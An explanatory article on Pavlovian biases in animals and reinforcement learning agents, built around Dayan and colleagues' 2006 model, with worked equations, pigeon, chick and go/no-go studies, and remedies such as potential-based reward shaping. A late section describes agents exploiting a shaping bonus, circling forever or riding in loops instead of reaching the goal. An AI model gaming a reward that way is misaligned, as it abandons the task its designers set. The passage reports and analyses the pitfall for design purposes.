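# Limiting Pavlovian biases in reinforcement learning agents

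## Pavlovian and instrumental control, and how they come into conflict

A Pavlovian bias is a built-in tendency to approach whatever predicts reward, and to withdraw from or hold still before whatever predicts harm, even when another action would lead to a better outcome. It is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs began to salivate at a signal after learning that it preceded food. Experimenters have since found such tendencies in pigeons, rats, chicks and people. They also matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent (a program, or a robot that runs one) learns from reward which actions to take. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents have no such bias. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) built one into a simple learning agent and found that it could make the agent lose much of its reward.

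Psychologists distinguish two procedures for teaching an animal. In a Pavlovian procedure, a signal such as a bell precedes an outcome such as meat, which arrives whatever the animal does. In an instrumental (or operant) procedure, the animal must first do something, such as press a lever. Most reinforcement learning models of conditioning assume that Pavlovian conditioning teaches predictions and instrumental conditioning teaches actions. Dayan and colleagues regard that division as a convenient fiction. An experimenter can tell that a dog predicts meat only from what the dog does, and many of the responses that accompany a prediction, such as approaching something or backing away from it, use the same muscles as instrumental actions, so an animal cannot do both when the two conflict.

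### Values, advantages and choice

Take a pigeon in front of a lit key, a small disc on the wall of its cage. It can peck (go) or hold back (no-go). The reward r is 1 if food follows and 0 if it does not. The value v of the situation is the reward the pigeon can expect there on average, and a simple rule learns it from trial to trial:

v(t+1) = v(t) + η (r(t) − v(t))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. If η is 0.2 and food comes every time, v rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on, approaching 1.

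An action value q is the reward to expect after one particular action. The agent learns it with the same rule, but updates it only on trials in which it took that action. The advantage of an action is q − v, its value minus the value of the situation. Suppose that holding back always brings food, pecking never does, and the bird holds back on 80% of trials. Then v settles near 0.8, so the advantage of holding back is about 0.2 and that of pecking is about −0.8.

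The softmax rule turns these numbers into a choice. For the pigeon it reads:

P(no-go) = exp(β·A(no-go)) / [exp(β·A(no-go)) + exp(β·A(go))]

Here A is the advantage and β is the choice sharpness, which sets how strongly the rule favours the better action. Both advantages contain the same v, which cancels, so only the difference between the action values affects the choice. At β = 0, the bird chooses either action with equal probability. With a difference of 1, as in the example, it holds back on 73% of trials at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and over 99% at β = 5.

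Many tasks take several steps to reach a reward, so value has to account for delay. The usual method is a discount factor γ below 1, which makes a reward of 1 worth γ^T when it is T steps away. At γ = 0.9, food with a reward of 1 is worth 0.729 when it is three steps away.

### Three controllers

A controller is a part of an agent that turns such quantities into a tendency towards some action. The Pavlovian controller learns what a situation predicts and triggers a response fixed in advance, which is approach for good predictions and withdrawal or freezing for bad ones. Experience can change the prediction but not the response that goes with it.

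The other two controllers are instrumental, and either can in principle learn any action that leads to reward. Habitual control, which computer scientists call model-free, chooses from stored action values without looking ahead. Goal-directed, or model-based, control uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of each action. The two respond differently when the world changes. If an agent learns that the food at the end of a familiar corridor has spoiled, goal-directed control stops choosing the corridor at once, whereas habitual control keeps choosing it until enough bad meals have lowered the stored value.

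Dayan and colleagues argue that the Pavlovian controller can share all its goals with the other two controllers and differ only in pursuing them with a short, rigid list of movements. They point to animals that will press a lever just to switch on a light that once accompanied food. This suggests that instrumental control also assigns value to the light, but it produces the lever press, while Pavlovian control moves the animal towards the light. Theories of self-control often explain lapses differently. When a dieter buys a cream bun, they hold either that the dieter discounts the future too steeply at short range, or that an emotional system with near goals overpowers a deliberative one with distant goals. Dayan and colleagues do not extend their account to every case of impatience, since people also discount steeply in purely intellectual tasks, where there is nothing to approach. But if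 they are right about the other cases, giving a biased agent better goals would not remove the bias.

### Pigeons that peck when pecking costs them food

Until the late 1960s, experimenters manually trained pigeons to peck a key by rewarding closer and closer approximations. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) instead lit the key briefly and then delivered grain regardless of what the bird did, and the birds began to peck the key anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds did not reliably start pecking if the grain came before the light or if the two came at unrelated times.

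The grain may have rewarded the pecks by accident. That cannot explain a bird's first peck, which happens before any grain has followed a peck, but it might explain the later ones. Williams and Williams (1969) ruled this out with an omission schedule, in which a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed unless the bird pecked. A peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Pecking that persists under this schedule is called negative automaintenance. Ten birds were trained under the rule from their first trial, and Lewon and Domjan report that all ten started pecking and nine kept it up. Other birds, which had earlier received grain after pecking, slowed only slightly when the rule was introduced and kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials. Before the pigeon work, Sheffield had used the same design with a dog named Vicki, who kept salivating through 800 trials in which salivating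 cancelled her food.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons a red key, on which pecks cancelled the grain, and a white key, on which pecks had no effect on it. The cancellation affected the pigeons' pecking but did not stop it. Schwartz and Williams also timed the pecks, and in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972) they describe short pecks, whose frequency did not depend on which pecks were rewarded, and long pecks, whose frequency did. They proposed that the short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern, which would mean that two different controllers produced the pecking.

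How much pecking survives is less certain. In a later experiment, Sanabria and colleagues saw far less of it, about as much as remains when a light stops predicting food. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the two laboratories had different sorts of bird. Some rats go to the lever that signals food ("sign-trackers") and others go straight to the food cup ("goal-trackers"), and pigeons may divide in the same way. Even in the first experiment by Williams and Williams, one pigeon collected over 90% of the available food. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results in simulation by changing little more than the weight of the Pavlovian-like part of their model. However, they tuned the parameters by hand and used the same simulated task for both experiments, although the key stayed lit after a peck only in Sanabria's. Their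 explanation is therefore possible but unproven. There is much firmer evidence that pigeons begin to peck even when pecking has only ever lost them food, and experimenters have found similar behaviour in rats and rabbits.

Another of the 1969 experiments added a second key, on which pecks did nothing. The pigeons shifted their pecks to this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys, the birds soon switched too. Instrumental control seems to be redirecting pecks that it cannot suppress, but Lesaint and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the harmless key attracts the bird more strongly because it comes to predict more food. Grain always follows the harmless key, but follows the other key only when the bird doesn't peck it.

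### Drifting trainees, retreating food and a fence

The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland had met the problem earlier. They trained over 6,000 animals from 38 species for fairs, shop displays and television, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their failures. A raccoon that had to drop coins into a metal box for food was reluctant to let go of a single coin. When it had two, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes, and the rubbing grew worse although it earned no food. Pigs that carried wooden coins to a "piggy bank" worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier increased this behavior. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet and no longer got enough to eat in a day.

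The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the intruding movements are part of how each species gets food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, and pigs root. The Brelands' evidence is a set of trainers' reports, which they say they picked "more or less at random", with no comparison groups. But the reports show more plainly than the pigeon experiments that the fault can appear after the animal has mastered the task. Dayan and colleagues propose that goal-directed control dominates early in training and habitual control later. A goal-directed planner can work out that clutching the coin delays the meal, but habitual control relies on stored values that don't include this prediction, so Pavlovian and habitual tendencies would compete on equal terms. They offered this as a hypothesis to be tested with lesion experiments.

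The Brelands used instrumental training throughout, but Pavlovian responses still interfered with it. Lewon and Domjan explain why instrumental training could not prevent this. An experimenter can use an omission schedule to study Pavlovian learning without rewarding the response, but cannot study instrumental learning without also making Pavlovian learning possible. Every instrumental task presents some cue or object before the reward, and the animal can always learn what it predicts.

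*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) tested this conflict by placing hungry four-day-old chicks in a straight runway with a food cup that moved whenever the chick moved, in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so walking ten centimetres towards the food widened the gap by ten centimetres, and walking the same distance away narrowed it by ten. For the 20 control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so ordinary approach still worked but took longer. Each chick had a minute per trial and ten trials a day for ten days. When everything the chick could see moved along with the cup, the experimental chicks reached it on 22% of trials and the controls on 94%. When only the cup moved, they reached it on 35% and 99% of trials, respectively. Once Hershberger switched off the mechanism that moved the cup, all groups succeeded nearly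 every time.

Dayan and colleagues say the chicks could not learn to run away from food to get it, which slightly overstates the result. One bird reached the cup on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, watching a strip of glitter tape above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was straight in front of it. If it looked down too early, it chased the cup like the others. Hershberger also explained the behavior differently. He held that a chick selects what it wants to see grow larger and its legs follow automatically, so reversing the visual feedback makes every correction an error. His experiment does not distinguish between this explanation and a Pavlovian urge to approach. On either account, most of the chicks did not learn to move away from the food after a hundred trials in which approaching it failed.

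The Pavlovian pull toward a reward is stronger when the reward is close. Dayan and colleagues recount an observation by Wolfgang Köhler, who studied animal problem solving in the 1910s, that dogs ran around a boomerang-shaped fence to reach food if he released them far enough away, but ran straight at the food and got stuck if they started close to it. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) similarly report that chicks managed a detour to their cagemates when the cagemates were far away and hidden by the barrier, though the cagemates' calls may have guided them.

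### The go/no-go task

Most of these cases involve approach because responses to threats are harder to study this way. A threatened animal may flee, freeze or fight, so an experimenter has no single built-in response to penalize. Holding still does appear clearly in a classic experiment by Estes and Skinner, which Lewon and Domjan describe. Rats were trained to press a lever for food, and occasionally heard a tone that ended in a shock. After a few such tones, they almost stopped pressing while the tone was on, although pressing still produced food as before.

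The go/no-go task brings both halves of the bias into one test for people. A picture appears, and the participant either presses a button or does not. Some pictures offer a chance to win money and others threaten a loss; for some the correct response is to press and for others to refrain. Participants have to discover by trial and error which is which. Crossing the two factors gives four kinds of trial:

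| | Winning a reward | Avoiding a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct response: act (go)** | Bias agrees | Bias conflicts |
| **Correct response: hold still (no-go)** | Bias conflicts | Bias agrees |

The conflict trials are therefore "no-go to win", where the prospect of a reward prompts a press that forfeits the reward, and "go to avoid losing", where the threat of a loss prompts stillness although only a press can prevent the loss. The pigeon on the omission schedule faces the first kind of conflict. Lesaint and colleagues cite an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many human participants also struggled to learn to hold still for a reward.

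A test needs all four kinds of trial. With only "go to win" and "no-go to avoid losing", someone who followed the bias and learned nothing about actions would still score very well. A common measure of the bias is average accuracy on the other two kinds, the conflict trials, subtracted from average accuracy on these two. A general tendency to press buttons cancels out in this measure because it raises accuracy on both kinds of go trial and lowers it on both kinds of no-go trial. Whether the measure is stable for one person from session to session is a separate question.

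### Why keep such a bias

An instrumental controller has to discover by trial and error which action works, while a Pavlovian controller only has to learn the prediction. Autoshaping therefore produces reliable pecking sooner than a procedure that feeds the bird only when it happens to peck. *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978) provides the strongest evidence that the response needs no practice. Woodruff and Starr force-fed chicks from hatching, so no chick had ever approached or touched food on its own. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but they did not do this when the key signalled sand. A response that needs no practice is very useful when a wrong first try can be fatal, as with a predator.

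Pavlovian control also saves time and calculation, because the animal doesn't have to search through possible futures before it moves. Lesaint and colleagues give the example of a hunter that reacts to the shadow of its prey without waiting to see the whole animal. The Pavlovian response is also usually right. Approaching food seldom makes it vanish, and a light placed beside the food would have helped a learner reach it. Dayan and colleagues therefore expected the Pavlovian weight ω, the share of choice left to the Pavlovian controller, to be fairly high by default, with other forms of control lowering it where it does damage.

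## Writing the bias into an agent and calculating the damage

Dayan and colleagues built the bias into an agent based on the pigeon that must leave a lit key alone to get food. The agent can hold back (N, for no-go) or peck (G, for go). Holding back always brings food, worth 1, and pecking always brings nothing. A single habitual controller represents all instrumental control, so the agent does no planning.

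The agent keeps a value v for the situation and the action values qN and qG. All three start at 0 and follow the update rule given earlier, with learning rate η. The agent updates v after every trial, but updates each action value only after trials on which it took that action. With practice, qN rises to 1 and qG stays at 0, while v settles near the share of trials on which the agent holds back.

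Without a bias, the softmax rule reduces to

p = σ(β(qN − qG))

where p is the chance of holding back, β is the choice sharpness and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into one half, 3 into about 0.95 and −3 into about 0.05.

### Why the pull has to favour one action

A Pavlovian influence has no effect on an agent's choices if it adds the value of the situation to the score of every action. If every score rises by the same amount c, every exponential in the softmax grows by the factor e^(βc), which cancels when the rule divides one exponential by the sum of them all. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, make this point about earlier models and design their own simulated search agents to avoid the problem. Their Pavlovian term raises the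 score of moves into a doorway that should improve radio reception, lowers the score of moves into areas without GPS, and leaves all other moves alone.

So a prediction of reward cannot bias choice on its own. The designer also has to say in advance which action goes with it. For the pigeon that action is pecking. Dayan and colleagues give the learned advantages a weight of 1 − ω and give pecking alone a bonus of ωv:

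score of N = (1 − ω)(qN − v)

score of G = (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Subtracting one from the other gives the new choice rule:

p = σ(β[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

The v inside the two advantages cancels as before, but the v in the bonus remains because only pecking receives the bonus. The paper describes ω as the reliability the agent assumes for its Pavlovian values, and presents this blend as one simple version among several possible.

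A first trial, calculated from their equations, shows how the rule works. Suppose η is 0.2, β is 5, and the agent happens to hold back and gets food. Both qN and v rise to 0.2. An unbiased agent would hold back on the next trial with probability 0.73. With ω = 0.2 the probability is 0.65. With ω = 0.8 it is 0.35, so the food has made the agent less likely to repeat the action that earned it. This happens whenever ω is above one half, because one reward raises qN and v equally and the rule gives v the larger weight.

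The same rule produces autoshaping. If food arrives whatever the agent does, v, qN and qG all approach 1, and the agent ends up pecking with probability σ(βω), although pecking gains it nothing. At β = 5 this probability is 0.73 for ω = 0.2 and 0.98 for ω = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an unbiased agent (ω = 0).

Dayan and colleagues also say that the bias would speed up learning if the built-in response were the correct one. They did not simulate this, and their formula does not produce a speedup when food depends strictly on the correct action. The lead of the correct action is then (1 − ω)q + ωv, where q is its learned value. Since v also falls on every trial where the agent does the wrong thing, it can never exceed q. The lead therefore cannot exceed q either, and an unbiased agent already has a lead of q. The two weights add up to one, so increasing the weight on the bias reduces the weight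 on what the agent has learned. A bonus added to the full advantages would avoid this reduction.

### Where the omission schedule settles

Once learning has settled, qN is 1, qG is 0 and v equals p, because the agent eats exactly as often as it holds back. Putting these into the choice rule gives

p = σ(β(1 − ω − ωp))

The right-hand side falls as p rises, so there is exactly one solution for each pair of ω and β. The solution is also the agent's average reward, so the agent loses a fraction 1 − p of its food.

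Dayan and colleagues simulated the agent at β = 5. Its probability of holding back started at one half and settled near 1 for ω = 0.2 and near 0.4 for ω = 0.8. Their text gives the learning rate as 0.1 and their figure caption as 0.2, but this affects only how quickly the probability settles. They also plotted the solutions over a range of both parameters and noted that at ω = 2/3 the agent holds back half the time whatever β is. The exact values below and the limits for very large β follow from the equation but are not in their paper.

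| Pavlovian weight ω | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0 |

At β = 5, the agent loses about 5% of its food with a weight of 0.2, about 31% with a weight of 0.5, and about 62% with a weight of 0.8. In all three cases, the agent has learned the correct values, 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking.

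With β = 5, the agent holds back on about a quarter of trials even at ω = 1, where the learned values have no influence. This happens because each peck loses the agent a meal, which lowers v, and a lower v weakens the urge to peck. If v stayed at 1, an agent with ω = 0.8 would hold back on only 5% of trials, not 38%. The problem is therefore milder under an omission schedule than in a task where the cue keeps its value however badly the agent does.

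More surprisingly, the columns of the table show that sharpening the agent's choices can make it perform worse. Designers often sharpen choices when an agent keeps making mistakes it should have learned to avoid, and many training schedules do so automatically. Shan and colleagues, for instance, decay the softmax temperature (the inverse of β) from 1.2 to 0.03. In the omission schedule, this eliminates the agent's mistakes if ω is at most one half. Between one half and two thirds, it helps, but p can never rise above (1 − ω)/ω. Above two thirds, it makes the agent worse.

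The reason is easiest to see with an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action. It pecks whenever ωv is larger than 1 − ω, or equivalently when v is above (1 − ω)/ω. If ω is below one half, that threshold is above 1, which v can never reach, so the agent never pecks. If ω is 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. The agent holds back until its food supply passes 25%, then pecks until the supply falls below 25%, so the supply stays near that level. A less decisive agent would hold back more often by accident.

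Bigger rewards have the same effect as sharper choice. If the food is worth R instead of 1, every term inside the brackets is multiplied by R, which is equivalent to multiplying β by R. In the model, a bigger reward therefore helps an agent whose Pavlovian weight is below two thirds and harms one whose weight is above it. If hunger makes food worth more, this is consistent with the Brelands' pigs, which dropped and rooted at their coins more when they were hungrier. But the Brelands reported no measurements from which anyone could estimate ω.

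### A light in a maze

Dayan and colleagues tested a more ordinary task than the omission schedule, which is an artificial trap. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 8 by 12 squares to reach food just inside an n-shaped fence. If it tries to cross the fence or leave the grid, it stays where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

They then switched on a light somewhere else in the maze. The light had earlier accompanied food, and it was visible from every square and attracted the agent. The score for each of the four moves now had two parts: the move's advantage for reaching the food, with weight 1 − ω, and its advantage for reaching the light, with weight ω. The second, Pavlovian part differs between directions, so it does not cancel.

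The choice sharpness, β, can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the values it acts on. It had to be much higher here than in the pigeon task (40, and 50 for the maps of each goal on its own), because neighbouring squares in a maze have similar values. Ten steps from the food, a step towards it is worth 0.349 and a step away 0.282. An agent choosing between those two moves would step towards the food 58% of the time at β = 5 and 96% of the time at β = 50.

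With a small ω, the agent still headed for the food. With a large ω, the whole pattern of movement reversed and led to the light. In between, the outcome depended on where the agent started. For each square, the paper calculates the chance that an agent starting there would reach the light before the food. It calls the region where this was likely an "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole. The region widened as ω grew, until it covered almost the entire maze.

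In a simplified case that is not in the paper, the agent stands on an open line between the food and the light. The pull of each falls by a tenth with every step of distance (γ = 0.9), so the agent turns towards the light when ω·γ^L is greater than (1 − ω)·γ^F, where L and F are the distances to the light and the food. With ω = 0.2, the light has to be about 13 steps closer than the food for the agent to turn towards it, and with ω = 0.35, about 6 steps closer. At ω = 0.5 the agent turns towards whichever is nearer, and at ω = 0.65 it turns towards the light even when the food is 5 steps closer. The point where the two pulls are equal is unstable, because every step towards the light strengthens its pull and weakens that of the food.

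Dayan and colleagues expect that an agent would go on to the food after reaching the light and engaging with it. In that case the bias would delay the meal but not prevent it, though at γ = 0.9 a ten-step detour still reduces the meal's value by about 65%. Their maps show only whether the agent reaches the light or the food first.

### What the model leaves out

The maze agent does not learn; the paper gives it finished values for both the food and the light and specifies how the two combine. Learning was expected to raise the same issues as in the pigeon task, but this was not tested. The light and the food also have the same nominal value, a choice the paper calls rather arbitrary, and the size of the captured region depends directly on it. In a grid, several routes to one goal are often equally short, so the agent can sometimes pick a move that serves both goals. But the paper points out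 that the capture also extends to squares where the two goals require opposite moves.

Another simplification probably makes the maze agent look better than it should. Its "Pavlovian" route to the light is the best route available given the fence. An animal's urge to approach seems cruder. Köhler's dogs, released close to food behind a fence, ran straight at the fence. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach values are "rather instrumental" and used them for convenience. An agent that headed directly for the light would sometimes get stuck against the fence and reach neither goal.

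They also left out how the balance shifts during training, although some pigeons in the 1969 experiments alternated between pecking and holding back. They did not model Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a separately learned cue changes how vigorously an animal performs an action it already knows. In the later simulations of *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026), the cue strengthens both the trained action and the Pavlovian response, and the two compete. The boost to the trained action shrinks with more Pavlovian training and grows with more instrumental training. If that is right, a single fixed ω can describe at most one stage of training.

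The largest gap concerns threats, where Dayan and colleagues found few experiments that set a Pavlovian response to harm directly against the action that would prevent it. In one of the few they cite, squirrel monkeys bit their restraining leash more when the experimenters punished them for biting it. For threats, the equivalent of the omission schedule is active avoidance, in which an animal escapes punishment only if it acts soon after a warning. *Reframing dopamine* (2023) explains that the Pavlovian response to the warning is to freeze, which prevents the required action.

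The 2006 equations can be extended to this case, though the authors did not do so. Let acting lead to 0 and holding still lead to −1, and let the same term, ωv, go to the action. Since v is now negative, it pushes the agent towards holding still. If p is now the chance of acting, the settled value solves

p = σ(β(1 − ω − ω(1 − p)))

This time the right-hand side rises with p, so the feedback works in the opposite direction. Freezing brings more punishment, which makes the warning more frightening and the agent more likely to freeze. At β = 5 and ω = 0.8, the agent correctly acts on only 6% of trials, compared with 38% correct choices in the omission schedule. With a weak bias the same feedback helps, because each successful escape makes the warning less frightening. At ω = 0.5, the agent correctly acts on 91% of trials, compared with 69% correct choices in the omission schedule. These results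 depend on the assumption that fear and appetite follow the same formula with the sign reversed, and there is little evidence on whether they do. If they do, a designer who sets ω by testing an agent only on rewards could badly misjudge what it will do under threat.

### Short-sighted goals or rigid actions

Dayan and colleagues wanted the model to explain human behavior as well as that of pigeons. They offered it as an alternative to the two theories of self-control that attribute the dieter's choice of the cream bun to how people value time.

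The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains this by proposing that people discount the future hyperbolically. In the usual formula, a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day and a person can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the rewards are worth 10 and 7.5, so the person prefers the smaller one. If both rewards are ten days further away, they are worth about 0.9 and 1.25, so the person prefers the larger one. The same person therefore plans to wait for the larger reward but takes the smaller one when the day comes. A constant discount factor such as γ cannot produce this reversal, because delaying both rewards equally shrinks their values by the same proportion.

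In the two-system theory of the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, the affective system responds only to short-term considerations, while the deliberative system responds to both short-term and long-term ones. The deliberative system can override the affective one through willpower, which takes effort. If people ignore the effort that willpower will take later, hyperbolic discounting follows as a by-product.

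Dayan and colleagues give both controllers the same goals. In their view, the Pavlovian controller only looks short-sighted because its few movements are aimed at things within reach. Someone walking to work might turn in at a bakery, or might choose a longer route because it passes the bakery. They use the second case to show that the pull need not be short-range, and in their maze a light could capture an agent from far away. They also object that the two-system theory groups habitual control with goal-directed control, although only goal-directed control deserves to be called deliberative.

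The omission schedule is their best evidence. A pigeon that pecks gets nothing, rather than a smaller reward sooner, and no discount rate, however steep, makes nothing better than grain a few seconds later, so impatience cannot explain the pecking. The human cases are much less clear, because the bun is an immediate reward and both of the other theories explain why someone would take it. Even in the maze, the time horizon has some influence. In the simplified version with the agent on a line and ω = 0.35, the agent follows the light if it is 6 steps closer than the food when γ is 0.9, but the light must be about 60 steps closer when γ is 0.99. More patience would therefore protect that agent, but it would make an agent with ω above one half follow the light from even further away.

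### Immediate rewards and the urge to press

For many years, nobody directly tested whether immediate rewards produce a Pavlovian bias of their own. *Pavlovian impatience* (Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues, 2024) did so using a modified go/no-go task, with a preregistered hypothesis and analysis. The task compared money today with money in 120 days, instead of the usual comparison between winning and avoiding a loss.

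They first asked each participant to choose repeatedly between €28 in 120 days and a smaller sum today, and adjusted the smaller sum until the participant was indifferent. On average this was about €13. The participant then played a game with four gems. Two required pressing the space bar within 600 milliseconds and two required holding still. Within each pair, one gem offered the immediate sum and the other the delayed €28. A coloured border showed which reward was at stake, but participants had to learn the correct response by trial and error, from feedback that was accurate only 80% of the time. Each gem appeared 50 times.

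The 184 participants pressed more often for immediate rewards than for delayed ones, with estimated probabilities of 0.60 and 0.52. The raw difference was only 4 percentage points, whereas the paper reports a median difference of 13 points across nine earlier studies that compared rewards with punishments. In separate analyses of trials where the correct response was to press and trials where it was to hold still, the effect was statistically clear only in the hold-still trials, though the difference between the two kinds of trial was not significant.

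Burghoorn and colleagues also fitted three learning models to the choices. The first adds a term to the score of pressing, positive for immediate rewards and negative for delayed ones, and leaves the score of holding still unchanged. This term works much like the bonus in the 2006 model. The other two assume that people learn faster when a press leads to an immediate reward, one in place of that term and the other in addition to it. All three models fitted about equally well, but only the first reproduced the observed pattern of behaviour in simulations, so the researchers tentatively preferred it.

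The study's weak point is how it matched the two rewards. Participants had been indifferent when choosing between them, but when they rated each reward on its own, they gave the immediate one 74 out of 100 and the delayed one 57. The pressing effect was significant only among people who rated the immediate reward higher. Participants may therefore have pressed more for the immediate reward because they liked it more, not because it was immediate.

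In *Intertemporal Pavlovian biases and links with mental health in the general population*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 389 participants. The effect was almost the same size as in the first study (0.19 versus 0.17 on the log-odds scale), and this time it was clear on both kinds of trial. Correct presses were also slightly faster for immediate rewards, though this measure was not very reliable. Participants again rated the immediate reward higher, but the size of that difference no longer predicted the strength of the effect, and participants who ranked the two rewards showed no consistent preference. These results make it less likely that liking the immediate reward more explains the effect, but they don't rule it out. The effect also varied a lot between participants, and many showed no effect or the opposite one.

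It is unclear whether this bias makes people impatient. In the first study, participants who had been more impatient in the money choices showed a stronger bias on the trials that required holding still. In the second, larger study, impatience and bias were unrelated. The pressing bias was also unrelated to the conditions that other researchers have linked to impatience, such as problem drinking, nicotine dependence and ADHD, but this is a weak test because impatience itself was unrelated to those conditions in this sample. The task also leaves out the temptation that the theory is about, because a participant who pressed when they should have held still got nothing, whereas the dieter who gives in gets a bun. Burghoorn and colleagues suggest a version in which a wrong press earns a small immediate reward.

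The bias in the two studies does not follow from the 2006 formula, although both studies present it as a development of the 2006 proposal. In that formula, the pull towards an action is ωv, so two cues with equal v should pull equally hard, however soon the reward arrives. If the rewards were matched in value, the Pavlovian controller must give extra weight to immediacy. It would then value outcomes differently from the controller that made the money choices, which is closer to Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's two systems with different goals than to a single set of goals pursued with rigid movements. If the rewards were not matched, the 2006 formula can still hold, but the experiments show only that people press more readily for what they value more.

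## Giving the built-in value a form that fades or cannot change the best policy

The pigeon agent of Dayan and colleagues loses food because its built-in bias towards pecking affects every choice, however much the agent has learned. A built-in value can instead set the agent's starting estimates, add to its reward, or take the form of a hand-designed controller whose actions the agent mixes with its own.

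| Where the built-in value enters | Does its influence fade? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Yes, with each update | A value that starts too low may take very long to correct |
| Extra reward | Depends on the form of the bonus | The agent collects the bonus and neglects the task |
| Hand-made controller, blended in | Only if its weight falls | The agent keeps the controller's faults |
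| Permanent term at the moment of choice | No | The agent acts against values it has learned correctly |

### Starting values

Suppose that pecking cancels the food, as before, but the agent's value for pecking starts at 1 instead of 0. Pecking brings no reward, so each peck reduces the value by a fraction η, the learning rate, leaving (1 − η)^n after n pecks. With η = 0.2, about 11% of the value remains after ten pecks and about 1% after twenty. At β = 5, the agent pecks on over 99% of trials at first, but it has about an even chance of not pecking at least once within seven trials. After it has received food a few times by not pecking, it behaves much like an unbiased agent. If the bias were instead a permanent term with ω = 0.8, the agent would still peck on 62% of trials after any amount of training.

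The bias on an action fades only when the agent tries the action and updates its value, so a starting value that is too low lasts much longer than one that is too high. Suppose an action is worth 1 but starts at −1, and the alternative is worth 0. An agent that always takes the higher-valued action never tries it. A softmax agent with β = 5 tries it on 0.7% of trials, so the first attempt comes after about 150 trials on average. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, reports a similar asymmetry for tasks with a distant goal. If values start too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task, but if they start too high and actions have predictable effects, it grows only polynomially.

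### A bonus that makes the agent circle

Extra reward is riskier because the agent can earn it repeatedly. For example, suppose an agent moves between two squares, A and C. From A, it can step to food, which is worth 1 and ends the episode, or to C, which has a light. From C, it can only go back to A. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Without the extra reward, eating at once from A is worth 1 and circling between A and C is worth 0.

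Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each visit to the light. An agent that circles forever collects it on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, which is worth

0.3 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58

This is more than the food is worth, so the best policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each situation) is to circle and never eat. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to 0.02, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep an agent circling if it gives more weight to future rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated cyclist, which rode in loops to collect a bonus meant to guide it to its goal.

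Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The agent receives the potential of the situation it enters and pays back the potential of the one it leaves.

In the loop, let the light have a potential of 0.3 and everything else a potential of 0. Stepping to the light adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 0.3 one step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 as seen from A. A full lap therefore adds 0 in total, while the food is still worth 1.

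The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along any path of T steps:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s(t+1)) − Φ(s(t))] = γ^T Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s(0)), with t running from 0 to T − 1

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends, γ^T shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero. Only −Φ(s(0)) remains, and it does not depend on what the agent does. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

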